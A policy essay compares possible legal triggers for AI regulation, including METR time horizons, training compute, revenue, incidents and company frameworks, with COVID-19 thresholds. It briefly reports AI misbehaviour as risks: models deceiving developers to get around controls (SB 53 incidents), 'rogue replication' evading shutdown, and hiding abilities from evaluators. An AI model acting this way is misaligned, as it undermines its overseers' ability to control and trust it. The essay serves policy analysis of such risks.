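The research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work. They included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of its index of AI capabilities. None of the six met the standard it expects of an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

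### Why equal jumps in the time horizon can differ

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. On its chart, a rise from 3 to 30 minutes therefore looks as large as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested the assumption on METR's own data for 26 AI systems. They replaced log₂(t) with a flexible function:

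ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂(t))

The function f converts the time a task takes a human into its difficulty for an AI system. It could take any shape, as long as longer tasks were never easier on average. It was close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. Tasks in that range were about equally hard for AI systems, so a system that could do the 3-minute ones was close to being able to do the 30-minute ones. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours took a much larger improvement.

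Nguyen and Fithian tested both methods on tasks they had held back, and the new curves predicted the results better than METR's approach on all twelve scores they calculated. The correction mostly affects older systems. It substantially changed the estimates for six systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, but the old and new curves are nearly the same for the strongest systems.

The same thing could happen again with longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising steadily with task length beyond about 30 hours, the limit of the tasks they studied. If 30-hour and 300-hour tasks were about equally hard for AI systems, a small improvement could take a model's time horizon from 30 hours to 300, and a 100-hour threshold would give hardly any warning.

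In *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, Lewis (2026) raises the broader objection that a benchmark can usually rank models but cannot show how much better one is than another. A small increase in score might reflect a huge gain in real ability or almost none. This objection matters less for a trigger than for a forecast, because a regulator applying a trigger only has to know whether a model is above the threshold, while predicting when the next model will cross it also requires the distances between scores to be meaningful.

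### Time horizons inside OpenAI and Google

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks METR's time horizons greatly overstate what AI systems can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style horizons with data that OpenAI and Google had published about tasks inside their own companies. At 80% success, the METR-style horizon was 33 times as long as the one based on OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one based on Google's. Naam also estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September. This was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which puts their horizons at about 12 minutes and 9 minutes respectively.

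The OpenAI data come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November. They show how often AI agents finished research tasks that staff had delegated to them, without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives success rates for two lengths of task, and METR's formula turns these into rough horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
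|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The last two rows assume that every task in a group has the same length, 2.8 hours in the shorter group and 5.7 hours in the longer. The 80% figures are especially rough because they extend the curve far below two hours, but the 16-minute estimate is close to Naam's 12 minutes, and Naam also found that the 80% horizon had grown slowly. The 50% horizon grew much faster, doubling about every five months. The curve became flatter between March and October, so the agents improved a great deal on long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

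The choice of reliability level also changes the size of the gap. At 50% reliability, METR's 27 hours is still about 12 times the OpenAI figure, but not all of that difference reflects how well the systems perform.

For METR's side of the comparison, Naam used estimates, not direct measurements. The estimates are based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The result also depends heavily on which model is used for METR's side. The factor is 33 when both estimates are for the same model and 133 when METR's side uses the best model available anywhere.

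METR and OpenAI may also measure the length of a task differently. METR times people who are new to a task. If OpenAI bases its hours on researchers who already know the project, a task it counts as three hours might take one of METR's contractors a full day. The same AI system would then have a shorter time horizon on OpenAI's scale.

Impossible tasks are another problem, which Naam lists among the objections to the comparison. Suppose one in five delegated tasks cannot succeed, because a file is missing or the idea behind the task is wrong. A perfect system would then succeed 80% of the time, and any real system would have an 80% horizon of zero. The 50% horizon would fall much less. METR tries to avoid such tasks, but a researcher with a new idea often cannot know in advance whether it will work.

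Staff also choose which tasks to delegate. As agents improve, staff may give them harder tasks, which would lower the success rate, or get better at picking suitable ones, which would raise it. OpenAI's mix of tasks changed between March and October, so the table doesn't show progress on a fixed set of tasks, which METR's chart is meant to do.

OpenAI's public statements can sound more impressive than its success rates. In the September instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On the October curve, agents would complete about one in six tasks that would take a person three working days. The announcement is consistent with that rate, because OpenAI claimed only that its system could do some tasks of that length.

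Naam is right that METR's time horizons are a poor guide to ordinary research work, and Newsroom America reports that OpenAI also found its models weaker on tasks from its employees than on those in METR's original suite. The factor of 33 is much less certain. A rule that sets a threshold at "a time horizon of 20 hours" is incomplete unless it also names the task suite and the success rate. The best models of late 2026 would exceed 20 hours on METR's tasks at a 50% success rate but fall far short of it on OpenAI's.

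### What the trend shows

The time horizon is most useful for measuring how fast AI systems are improving at software and research tasks. Kwa considers the slope of the long-run trend more important than the exact horizon of any one model. Many errors affect every model equally, so they don't change the slope. If METR's human times were all 30% too long, every horizon would be 30% too long, but the doubling time would be the same. Similarly, estimates of R aren't biased when tests miss a constant share of infections.

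When ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data in several ways, the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, although individual horizons changed much more. An error that grows with task length would distort the doubling time more. Most of the longer tasks have expert estimates instead of measured human times, so if experts consistently misjudge how long such tasks take, METR could be wrong about how much progress has sped up.

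A well-measured trend can still change. The original paper extrapolated the trend at the time to a horizon of one month of work, or 167 hours, in about 2030. If the best models' horizon doubles every 3.6 months from its November 2026 level of 27 hours, it will reach 167 hours in about September 2027. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from 2026, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted that growth would probably slow again in 2026 or 2027. The November figures show no slowdown yet. METR's chart gave policy-makers early evidence of the acceleration that no single model's results could have provided.

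The meaning of a horizon of months is also unclear. All the tasks in METR's original suite are self-contained, but most projects that take people months involve working with others. Kwa asks which worker a system with a three-year horizon could replace: one who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who works completely independently. He concludes there is no right answer, because no task in the suite involves a conversation with a person.

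### Biological and cyber misuse

The time horizon is weak evidence about specific dangers, such as an AI system helping someone make a pathogen. METR does not list biology among the main subjects of its tasks. Making a pathogen also requires materials and laboratory skills, and an AI system might contribute mainly by giving advice. METR tests systems that work alone at a computer, so its results do not measure how much a system could help a novice in a laboratory.

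The time horizon is more closely connected to cyberattacks, because METR's suite includes cybersecurity tasks. But it combines them with software engineering and machine learning tasks, so a model that became much better at breaking into computer systems, and only slightly better at everything else, would show a modest rise in its time horizon.

A success rate of 50% is also the wrong standard for many attacks. A criminal may be content with one success in ten, whereas an office that uses AI for its accounts needs it to be right nearly every time. Lewis makes the same point about scientific breakthroughs, where any success could transform a field. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, but its 10% horizon on the same curve is about 34 hours, although the curve has too few parameters to be accurate at that end.

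Repeated attempts at the same target may not help the attacker much, because AI systems tend either to solve a given task every time or to fail every time. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, every run had the same result. Trying other targets is more promising. An attacker with a 10% chance of breaking into each of 20 unrelated targets has an 88% chance of breaking into at least one.

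## Choosing what an AI rule should be triggered by

The time horizon is a poor measure of some dangers, such as help with making a pathogen. To address these, legislators could base a rule on the amount of computation used to train a model, the developer's revenue or spending, the model's scores on tests for a specific danger, the number of people who use it, or the number of reported incidents.

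In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the largest AI models, and asked a group of researchers for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), advises legislators to start from the purpose of a rule and choose a quantity that fits it. It also advises them to consider when a developer can learn the value, how hard it is to measure, and whether anyone else can verify it. The table compares six candidate quantities on four questions of this kind.

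| Possible trigger | Known before the model exists? | Can an outsider check it? | Does it track the danger? | How fast does it go out of date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, developers budget for it | Partly, from data centre and cloud records | Loosely | Fast |
| Developer's revenue or spending | Yes | Revenue yes, AI spending less easily | Hardly at all | Slowly |
| Time horizon | Only as a forecast | Yes, with access to the model | Fairly well for software and research work, poorly for biology | When models outgrow the task suite |
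| Tests for a specific danger | No | Yes, with access and expertise | Best, but only for the danger tested | When models outgrow the tests |
| Number of users | No | Partly, and hardly at all for models people download | Only for harms that grow with use | Slowly |
| Reported incidents | No | Partly, since it depends on who reports | Directly, but after the event | Slowly |

No candidate trigger does well on every criterion. Developers know compute and revenue early, but neither measures what a model can do. Incidents are much closer to the harm but come much later. Governments faced a similar trade-off in the pandemic. Hospital admissions were closer to the outcome ministers feared than case counts were, but they came about ten days after infection. For AI, the timing also limits which duties a rule can impose. As Bommasani and colleagues point out, a developer can hardly follow a rule about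 its training data if it learns only after release that the rule applies.

### What laws and bills use now

Most AI laws that set a numerical threshold use training compute. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed such a cluster would take about twelve days to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the government would learn who could carry out a large training run as well as who had done so. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) treats the order as proof that officials can administer compute reporting, although nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if a developer wanted to mislead the government.

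The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold and does not rely on it alone. Its heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 51 Classification of General-Purpose AI Models*, a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with technical tools such as benchmarks, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page. They may contest the presumption with evidence about the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI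 models* (2025).

The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ operations. An annex to the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the size of the model and its training data, its benchmark results, and its reach, for example whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A panel of scientists can alert the Commission to models that the compute threshold misses.

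California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, uses both compute and revenue as triggers. The statute (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Every frontier developer must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting affiliated companies, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold still have the first two duties, although *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes SB 53 as covering only companies above it.

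The current text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same thresholds as California's law, 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. An earlier Senate text defined a large developer by compute spending, with thresholds of $5 million for one model and $100 million in total. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment replaced that definition with California's revenue test. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

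Bills in Congress also use compute thresholds. In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a sympathetic summary from the Canary Institute, puts the basic threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Heavier duties depend on revenue and on AI spending over three years, with thresholds of $50 million and $1 billion for one tier and $5 billion and $10 billion for the next. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want to require federal testing above a compute threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

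A threshold of 10²⁵ covers many more models than one of 10²⁶. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI listed around fifteen models between the two values and only three above 10²⁶ (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5). Anthropic's Mythos, whose hacking ability had worried the White House the month before, was not among the three. Either Mythos needed less compute than some older models or outsiders did not know enough to estimate how much it had used, and both possibilities are problems for a rule based on compute.

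### The case for compute

A developer can calculate training compute before starting. For language models, a common approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text the model learns from. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold and below California's. A developer planning such a model therefore knows most of its legal duties before spending anything on the training run.

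An outsider can make a similar calculation from the hardware. If 20,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second for 60 days, the total is about 4 × 10²⁵. Cloud companies already record chip use for billing, so they could confirm such a figure, but nobody is currently required to. Their records also don't cover training in a company's own data centres. Ansari finds that the EU, US and UK approaches have all relied on numbers that developers report themselves.

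LawAI, a legal research institute, told the California group that compute was the best available threshold, though an imperfect one, because it is clear, measurable, verifiable and correlated with risk. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) also choose compute in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. They propose an international system that could halt dangerous training runs, and testing a finished model comes too late for that. They also object that tests for dangerous abilities can't address unknown ways for a model to fail. A limit on compute applies whether or not anyone has foreseen the danger, but it only helps if models trained with more compute are more dangerous.

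### The case against compute

The EU's AI Act sets a demanding standard for its own threshold. One of its recitals says thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and risk. Compute was a better predictor when the EU chose it than it is now.

One reason is inference, the computation a model performs when someone uses it. A model can make many attempts at a problem and keep the best, or reason for much longer before it answers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives an example in which an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that does more work at inference. That is a tenth of the training computation that would trigger the EU's presumption and a hundredth of what would trigger California's law. Software that lets a model use tools and keep notes can also add ability without further training.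 Ansari found that the EU's threshold, the revoked US order and the UK's emerging code all leave out inference.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses compute as its example of a proxy going wrong. Early rules focused on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, but reinforcement learning and inference have since become relatively more important. SB 53 and the RAISE Act partly correct for this by counting reinforcement learning and other later training towards the 10²⁶ threshold, but neither counts inference.

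Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training compute. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation model with less than 10²⁵ operations in four years. The compute used in the largest training runs has also doubled about every six months on Ansari's figures, or grown tenfold in 20 months. A fixed threshold therefore produces more false alarms over time as ordinary models grow past it, and more missed alarms as dangerous models become possible below it, even if no developer deliberately stays under it.

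Critics predicted both problems for SB 1047, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). In Europe, the false alarms may come first. In April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would pass 10²⁵ within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to this.

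Bommasani and colleagues add that compute doesn't reflect how people distribute and use a model, and that it varies enormously between models for text, images and other kinds of data. They advise against using compute alone, and think that if legislators use it at all, it may work best as an easy-to-apply first filter to find developers that deserve a closer look. The group received more than 60 responses to its draft. Some respondents defended compute thresholds and others wanted a stronger rejection, but everyone who discussed the thresholds agreed that they have significant flaws.

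Using compute as a filter limits the harm from false alarms, because a harmless model that crosses the threshold only has to go through further tests. It helps much less with dangerous models that stay below the threshold, since nobody examines them more closely.

### Revenue and spending

Revenue is easy to check but is almost no guide to danger. Legislators use it mainly to spare small companies paperwork they can't afford. It works well for that, but not for identifying the developers whose models matter. An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act set its thresholds by revenue alone, so a company with billions from investors and nothing to sell could have trained the most advanced models without any obligations under the act. The later version removed the revenue test from its lowest tier and added AI spending to the tests for the higher tiers.

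Other measures of company size have similar problems. Bommasani and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that a small developer can build an influential model, and note that even Anthropic and OpenAI may count as small if a rule measures size by number of employees. A rule based on size could also apply to a large bank or carmaker that is only experimenting with AI.

Spending on AI development is a better measure because it at least relates to the activity being regulated. A second Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper argues for regulating frontier AI companies as a whole instead of their individual models. This approach covers models a company uses only internally, without anyone having to add up the compute behind each. But spending is harder to define than revenue, so the FRONTIER Act had to specify that money counts however a company's accountants classify it.

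### Users and incidents

A trigger based on the number of users makes sense for harms that grow with use, such as bad medical advice or unfair hiring decisions. The EU already uses one for online platforms, which face extra scrutiny once they have 45 million monthly users there. Such a trigger works poorly for catastrophic risks. Anthropic gave Mythos only a restricted release in April 2026, so a rule based on user numbers would have ranked it below many harmless chatbots. Developers who let people download a model may also not know how many people use it.

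Incident reports can reveal dangers that no legislator thought to list. Bommasani and colleagues recommend collecting them for this reason, beginning with a narrow set of harms so that reports are consistent. Incident reports have two weaknesses as a trigger. The first is underreporting, which occurs even where reports are compulsory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. The second is that the count will rise if developers get better at reporting, even if the danger hasn't changed, just as recorded COVID-19 cases rose when countries expanded testing.

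The other weakness is delay. Three of SB 53's four categories of critical safety incident require that people have already been killed or injured or, in one category, that property damage has exceeded $1 billion. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The FRONTIER Act would also count unauthorised access to a model or loss of control over it, even if nobody was hurt. Those events are more useful as triggers because they can happen before the catastrophe the rule is meant to prevent.

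### Tests for a specific danger, and company policies

American law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million, and any competent laboratory can test whether a toy complies. Bommasani and colleagues offer this limit as a model for rules based on what an AI system can do, but AI has no equally settled test. METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025), a submission to the US government, describes one method, the uplift experiment. Researchers ask some participants to carry out important steps of a dangerous task with an AI system and others to do the same with ordinary tools such as search engines, then compare the results. The experiment produces a number for how much the AI system helps, but someone still has to decide how much help should trigger a rule.

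AI companies leave that decision to themselves. Their safety policies set capability thresholds, which describe a dangerous ability in words. In the versions they published in 2025:

- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
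- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had one for models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats.
- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had one for models that could cut the cost of a high-impact cyberattack by a factor of ten or more.

Google DeepMind's threshold contains a number, but the company has to estimate from tests what a serious cyberattack would cost with and without a particular model, much as Anthropic has to judge what "significantly help" means.

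This freedom can make a company more cautious. In May 2025 Anthropic put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model met its weapons threshold, though it had not established this. OpenAI made a similar decision about its ChatGPT agent two months later. Anthropic can also act on a forecast. In November 2026 it declared its threshold for AI-accelerated research met because of what it expected from future models. A rule triggered only when a score reaches a set value would not have required any of these decisions.

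The same freedom lets a company decide that a worrying result doesn't count. Brundage and colleagues find that company policies often set very high levels for unacceptable risk and make vague claims about how well safeguards work. METR's submission notes that developers use different thresholds and measure them in different ways. It quotes Google DeepMind's warning that whether the company follows its own framework may depend on whether others adopt similar measures.

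SB 53 and the RAISE Act give these policies some legal force. A large developer must define capability thresholds, publish them in its framework and follow that framework. But neither law sets the thresholds, so a company can choose lenient ones. It can also change them if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Bommasani and colleagues warn, citing an earlier AI policy in New York, that when companies decide for themselves whether a rule covers them, so few may comply that the rule has little effect.

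### The export-control order of June 2026

The US government's most forceful action against an AI model so far did not depend on a published number. Mythos could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems without human help. After its restricted release, the White House briefly considered requiring developers to submit their most capable models for review. Roll Call reported that the executive order President Trump signed in early June was voluntary. CSIS describes it as a framework for companies to give the government access to models before release.

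On 12 June the government issued an export-control directive barring people who were not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Anthropic had to withdraw both models and restored them on 1 July, according to an October 2026 analysis by Lawfare. The government had not published a compute or test-score threshold for issuing such an order.

This let officials respond quickly to an ability that no US law used as a trigger. But other developers had to plan without knowing whether their next model would get the same treatment, and outsiders had no standard for judging whether the government was treating companies alike. A published trigger would have helped with both problems, but only if the people who wrote it had thought to include the ability to find software vulnerabilities.

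The FRONTIER Act would also let officials act without a number, but under more constraints. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model after making a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would get a prompt hearing at which the government had to prove its case. The order would expire after 45 days, or after 90 days once final, unless the Secretary made a new finding.

### Could a time horizon be the trigger?

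As of December 2026, no law, bill or treaty proposal appears to use a time horizon as its trigger. The laws and proposals that set numerical thresholds for AI developers use compute, revenue or spending, and Al Ramiah and colleagues' plan for an international pause uses compute.

EU law comes closest to using a time horizon as a trigger. The European Commission can consider benchmarks when it decides whether a model poses systemic risk, and according to its guidance on AI agents, a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. A long time horizon could therefore be evidence for designating a model, though no particular value would require it. METR's own submission recommended that developers report training runs above "computational or capability thresholds" and that the government develop standards for measuring how well AI systems work independently on long tasks. It did not propose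 a time horizon at which any duty should begin.

The time horizon would avoid some of compute's main faults. It measures what a finished system can do, so it reflects extra inference, better software around the model and more efficient training. But before training, a developer can only forecast it, and the published trend describes the best models, not the one a particular company is about to build. The same model may also score differently with different tools or more inference compute, so a rule would have to specify those conditions as well as the task suite and success rate.

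Brundage and colleagues suggest another way to use capability scores, defining a frontier system as one whose performance on general benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. This threshold rises as models improve, so nobody has to amend it, but companies would find it harder to predict than a compute figure. It would also miss a model trained on specialised data that is dangerous in one field but does poorly on general tests. Brundage and colleagues would consider separate thresholds for such dangers.

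Al Ramiah and colleagues would keep compute as the trigger and use broad capability tests to adjust it. If a new model matched the previous best with a tenth of the compute, regulators would know that the old threshold had become too high. A time horizon might work reasonably well as such a test, because an error that affected every model equally would have little effect on the comparison.

METR's submission suggests basing reporting and outside oversight on the scale of training or deployment, and stronger security on capability. Using different triggers for different duties seems the most sensible arrangement. A government that wants notice of a training run needs a number that is available before the run begins, and compute is the obvious choice. Decisions about how heavily to guard the finished model can wait for test results. A time horizon would be relevant evidence if the worry is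 that the model could automate AI research, but regulators worried about a pathogen need a test of whether the model helps people make one.

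## Setting the threshold and knowing when to change it

A threshold can come from a turning point in the thing measured, as with R, where an epidemic grows above 1 and shrinks below it. It can also come from the capacity of a system, such as the number of intensive care beds in a hospital. Often it is a round number that people with different interests were willing to accept. The origin of a threshold shows what would justify changing it. A threshold based on capacity should change when capacity does, but a negotiated number gives no indication of when to change it, so people can only negotiate again.

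No particular time horizon marks a change in what an AI system can do, not even eight hours (a working day) or 40 hours (a working week). Anyone who sets a threshold in hours therefore has to justify it with an estimate of danger or negotiate a number. Germany's incidence thresholds were based on an argument about capacity at first, and increasingly on negotiation later.

### Germany's 50 cases per 100,000

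On 6 May 2020, Merkel and the leaders of the 16 German states agreed that any district with more than 50 new infections per 100,000 people in seven days would have to bring back restrictions. If the outbreak was confined to one place, such as a nursing home, the restrictions could apply to that place alone.

The figure of 50 was based on contact-tracing capacity. The federal and state governments had agreed that local health offices should have at least one team of five tracers for every 20,000 residents. At an incidence of 50, such a team receives ten new cases a week, or two per tracer. If each patient has had ten close contacts, every tracer has 20 people a week to find and follow up. Officials feared that above this level, tracers would fall behind and infected people would pass on the virus before anyone reached them. The epidemic would then grow faster, which would put the tracers further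 behind.

This was a good reason to have a threshold, but it did not make 50 an exact limit. A tracing team's workload depends on how many people each patient has met. With 20 contacts per patient instead of ten, the same team would reach its limit at an incidence of 25. Easing the lockdown, which the mechanism was supposed to make safe, gave people more contacts.

In October 2020 the leaders added a lower threshold of 35, at which districts had to extend mask rules and limit private parties. Parliament wrote both 35 and 50 into the Infection Protection Act in November. On 10 February 2021, with a more contagious variant spreading, the leaders decided that shops could reopen only once incidence was stable at 35 or below. Three weeks later they agreed to allow shopping by appointment up to an incidence of 100 and to bring back restrictions only after three days above it. Contact tracing capacity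 had not tripled in those three weeks, and the variant was still spreading. The main change was that the public had become less patient with a lockdown that had lasted all winter.

Several states then failed to apply the restrictions they had agreed to at 100, so in April parliament turned the agreement into federal law. A district that spent three days in a row above 100 had to impose a night curfew and limit private meetings. After three days above 165, its schools had to stop teaching in person. The draft law had set the school threshold at 200, but the governing parties lowered it to 165 in the week of the vote. The new threshold was about the same as the national incidence that week and didn't match any known limit on what the health offices or hospitals could handle.

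The federal law nevertheless bound state leaders, which the earlier agreements had not done. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the law that November, accepting that parliament had some latitude in judging the danger. A negotiated threshold can work as a commitment even when nobody can show that it is the right number.

### The switch to hospital admissions

By the end of August 2021, about 60% of people in Germany were fully vaccinated. They could still catch the virus, but they were much less likely to become seriously ill. Suppose 5% of infected people needed hospital treatment before vaccination and 1% did afterwards. An incidence of 50 weekly cases per 100,000 people would have led to 2.5 hospital admissions before vaccination, and an incidence of 250 would lead to the same number afterwards. The health minister, Jens Spahn, argued that the threshold of 50 had been designed for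 an unvaccinated population.

In September parliament made hospital admissions the main measure, counted as COVID-19 patients admitted per 100,000 people in seven days. Each state could set its own thresholds. On 18 November the leaders agreed on common ones. Above 3, states would admit only vaccinated or recovered people to much of public life. Above 6, those people would also need a negative test in some settings, and above 9 the states would consider further restrictions.

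The latest value of the new number was always too low. The Robert Koch Institute counted each patient under the date a health office registered the infection. Someone who tested positive on 1 November and went into hospital on 10 November counted towards the figure for 1 November. The figure for the most recent week therefore left out people whose infections were registered that week but who went into hospital later, as well as patients whose hospitals had not yet reported them. If half the eventual patients were missing, a state with a true rate of 6 would publish a rate of 3 and apply the milder rules.

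Wolffram and colleagues (2023) found that a figure could take weeks or even months to settle. They compared eight statistical methods for correcting the figures as they came in. The methods removed much of the error, but most still gave slightly low estimates.

In late November the German air force began flying intensive care patients out of overcrowded hospitals in Bavaria. On 2 December the leaders brought back case incidence for some decisions, closing nightclubs and limiting private parties in districts above 350. Vaccination had given them a sound reason to abandon the old thresholds, but they made the mistake of relying on a replacement whose newest values were the least complete, and a trigger uses the newest values.

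### New York's 3% rule for schools

In the summer of 2020, Mayor Bill de Blasio promised to close New York City's public schools if 3% of coronavirus tests across the city came back positive, averaged over seven days. The state's rule would have closed schools only above 9%. De Blasio meant the stricter number to reassure parents and teachers when nobody knew how much the virus would spread in the city's classrooms.

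The average reached 3% on 18 November, and the schools closed the next day. About 300,000 pupils who had been attending in person had to stay at home. By then the city had been testing at random in schools for weeks, and only about 0.2% of those tests were positive. Gyms and indoor restaurants, which the state controlled, stayed open.

The state put the city's average at about 2.5% on the day the city announced 3%. The figures differed partly because the city dated each test by when the sample was taken, while the state used the date of the result. If the same rule had been applied to the state's figures, the schools would have been open the next morning.

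Test positivity is an unreliable basis for a threshold because it depends on who gets tested. In a city that closes its schools when positivity reaches 3%, 1,500 positives in 50,000 tests would close them. If another 10,000 people then get tested before visiting relatives, and 1% of them are positive, positivity drops to 2.7% and the schools can open, even though the city has found 100 more infections.

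De Blasio defended the closure by saying that the city had set a clear standard and had to keep its word. Eleven days later, he announced that primary schools would reopen on 7 December and that the city was dropping the 3% rule. By then, citywide positivity had risen to almost 4%. Under the new plan, the city would test a sample of pupils every week and close individual schools where the virus was spreading.

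The new plan was better, but under the old rule the city had closed schools against its own evidence, and it then broke the promise that had been the main argument for closing them. If the city had planned a review for late October, a few weeks after schools opened, it could have changed the rule before it closed schools, and the change would have looked less like an excuse.

### Separate thresholds for switching on and off

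A rule with a single threshold can impose restrictions, lift them days later and impose them again the next week. *Report 9* (Ferguson and colleagues, 2020), the Imperial College London modelling study of 16 March 2020 that helped push the British government towards a lockdown, avoided this by using a lower threshold for lifting restrictions than for imposing them. In its simulations, social distancing and school closures began when the number of new intensive care patients with COVID-19 in Great Britain in one week passed a set level, which ranged from 60 to 400 across the simulations. The restrictions ended only when the weekly number had fallen to a fraction of that level, such as a quarter or a half.

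In the report's main illustration, restrictions began at 100 patients a week, ended at 50, and were in force about two thirds of the time. To see how such a share can arise, take a simplified example in which weekly admissions halve every two weeks under restrictions and double every week without them. Falling from 100 to 50 takes two weeks and climbing back takes one, so restrictions apply for two weeks in every three. If they end at 25 instead, the fall takes four weeks and the climb takes two, so restrictions still apply two thirds of the time.

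The gap between the two thresholds therefore determines how often a government imposes and lifts restrictions, while the speeds of growth and decline determine the share of time spent under them. *Report 9* found the same pattern. Lowering the threshold for lifting restrictions made each period of restrictions longer and reduced deaths, because the epidemic spent more time at low levels, but it did not change the share of time spent under restrictions.

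Germany's federal law separated the two decisions by time. Restrictions began after three days above 100 and ended after five working days below it.

For AI, the longest time horizon of any model has only gone up, so a rule for the whole industry may never need to switch off. But a single model's reading can go down. On 20 February 2026 METR published a time horizon of about 14.5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On 3 March it corrected a mistake in its calculation. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), and left Opus 4.6 at 12 hours. Under a law with a threshold of 14 hours, Anthropic would have had extra duties for only eleven days. A drafter could prevent such a quick reversal by keeping the duties in force until a model's reading falls below a second, lower value, such as 10 hours.

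### How METR argued from hours to low risk

METR has already used time horizons to judge whether AI models are dangerous. In August 2025 it concluded, partly from GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to lead to AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold or to "rogue replication". In rogue replication, an AI system obtains the money and computers it needs to keep running and evades attempts to shut it down.

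That November, METR made the argument in more detail for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model with a measured time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. To estimate what OpenAI might build over the next six months, METR extended the past trend from many resampled versions of its data. It also allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had been using an equally capable model internally for some time. It then took a value near the top of the resulting range, a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026.

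METR expected most reasonable versions of this forecast to stay below 20 hours, and it thought either danger would require more than 20 hours, for two reasons. First, AI agents do worse in messy situations than on METR's tasks. The report mentions agents that could solve hour-long programming problems but made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine. Second, a tenfold speed-up is very demanding. If checking and correcting an AI system's code takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it by hand, researchers cannot work ten times faster, even if the AI writes the code instantly, unless they stop checking most of it.

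METR based its argument on the number, on a reading of the model's reasoning for signs that it was hiding its abilities, and on written assurances from OpenAI that METR had not verified. METR warned that a breakthrough in algorithms or an unusually large increase in computing power could break the trend.

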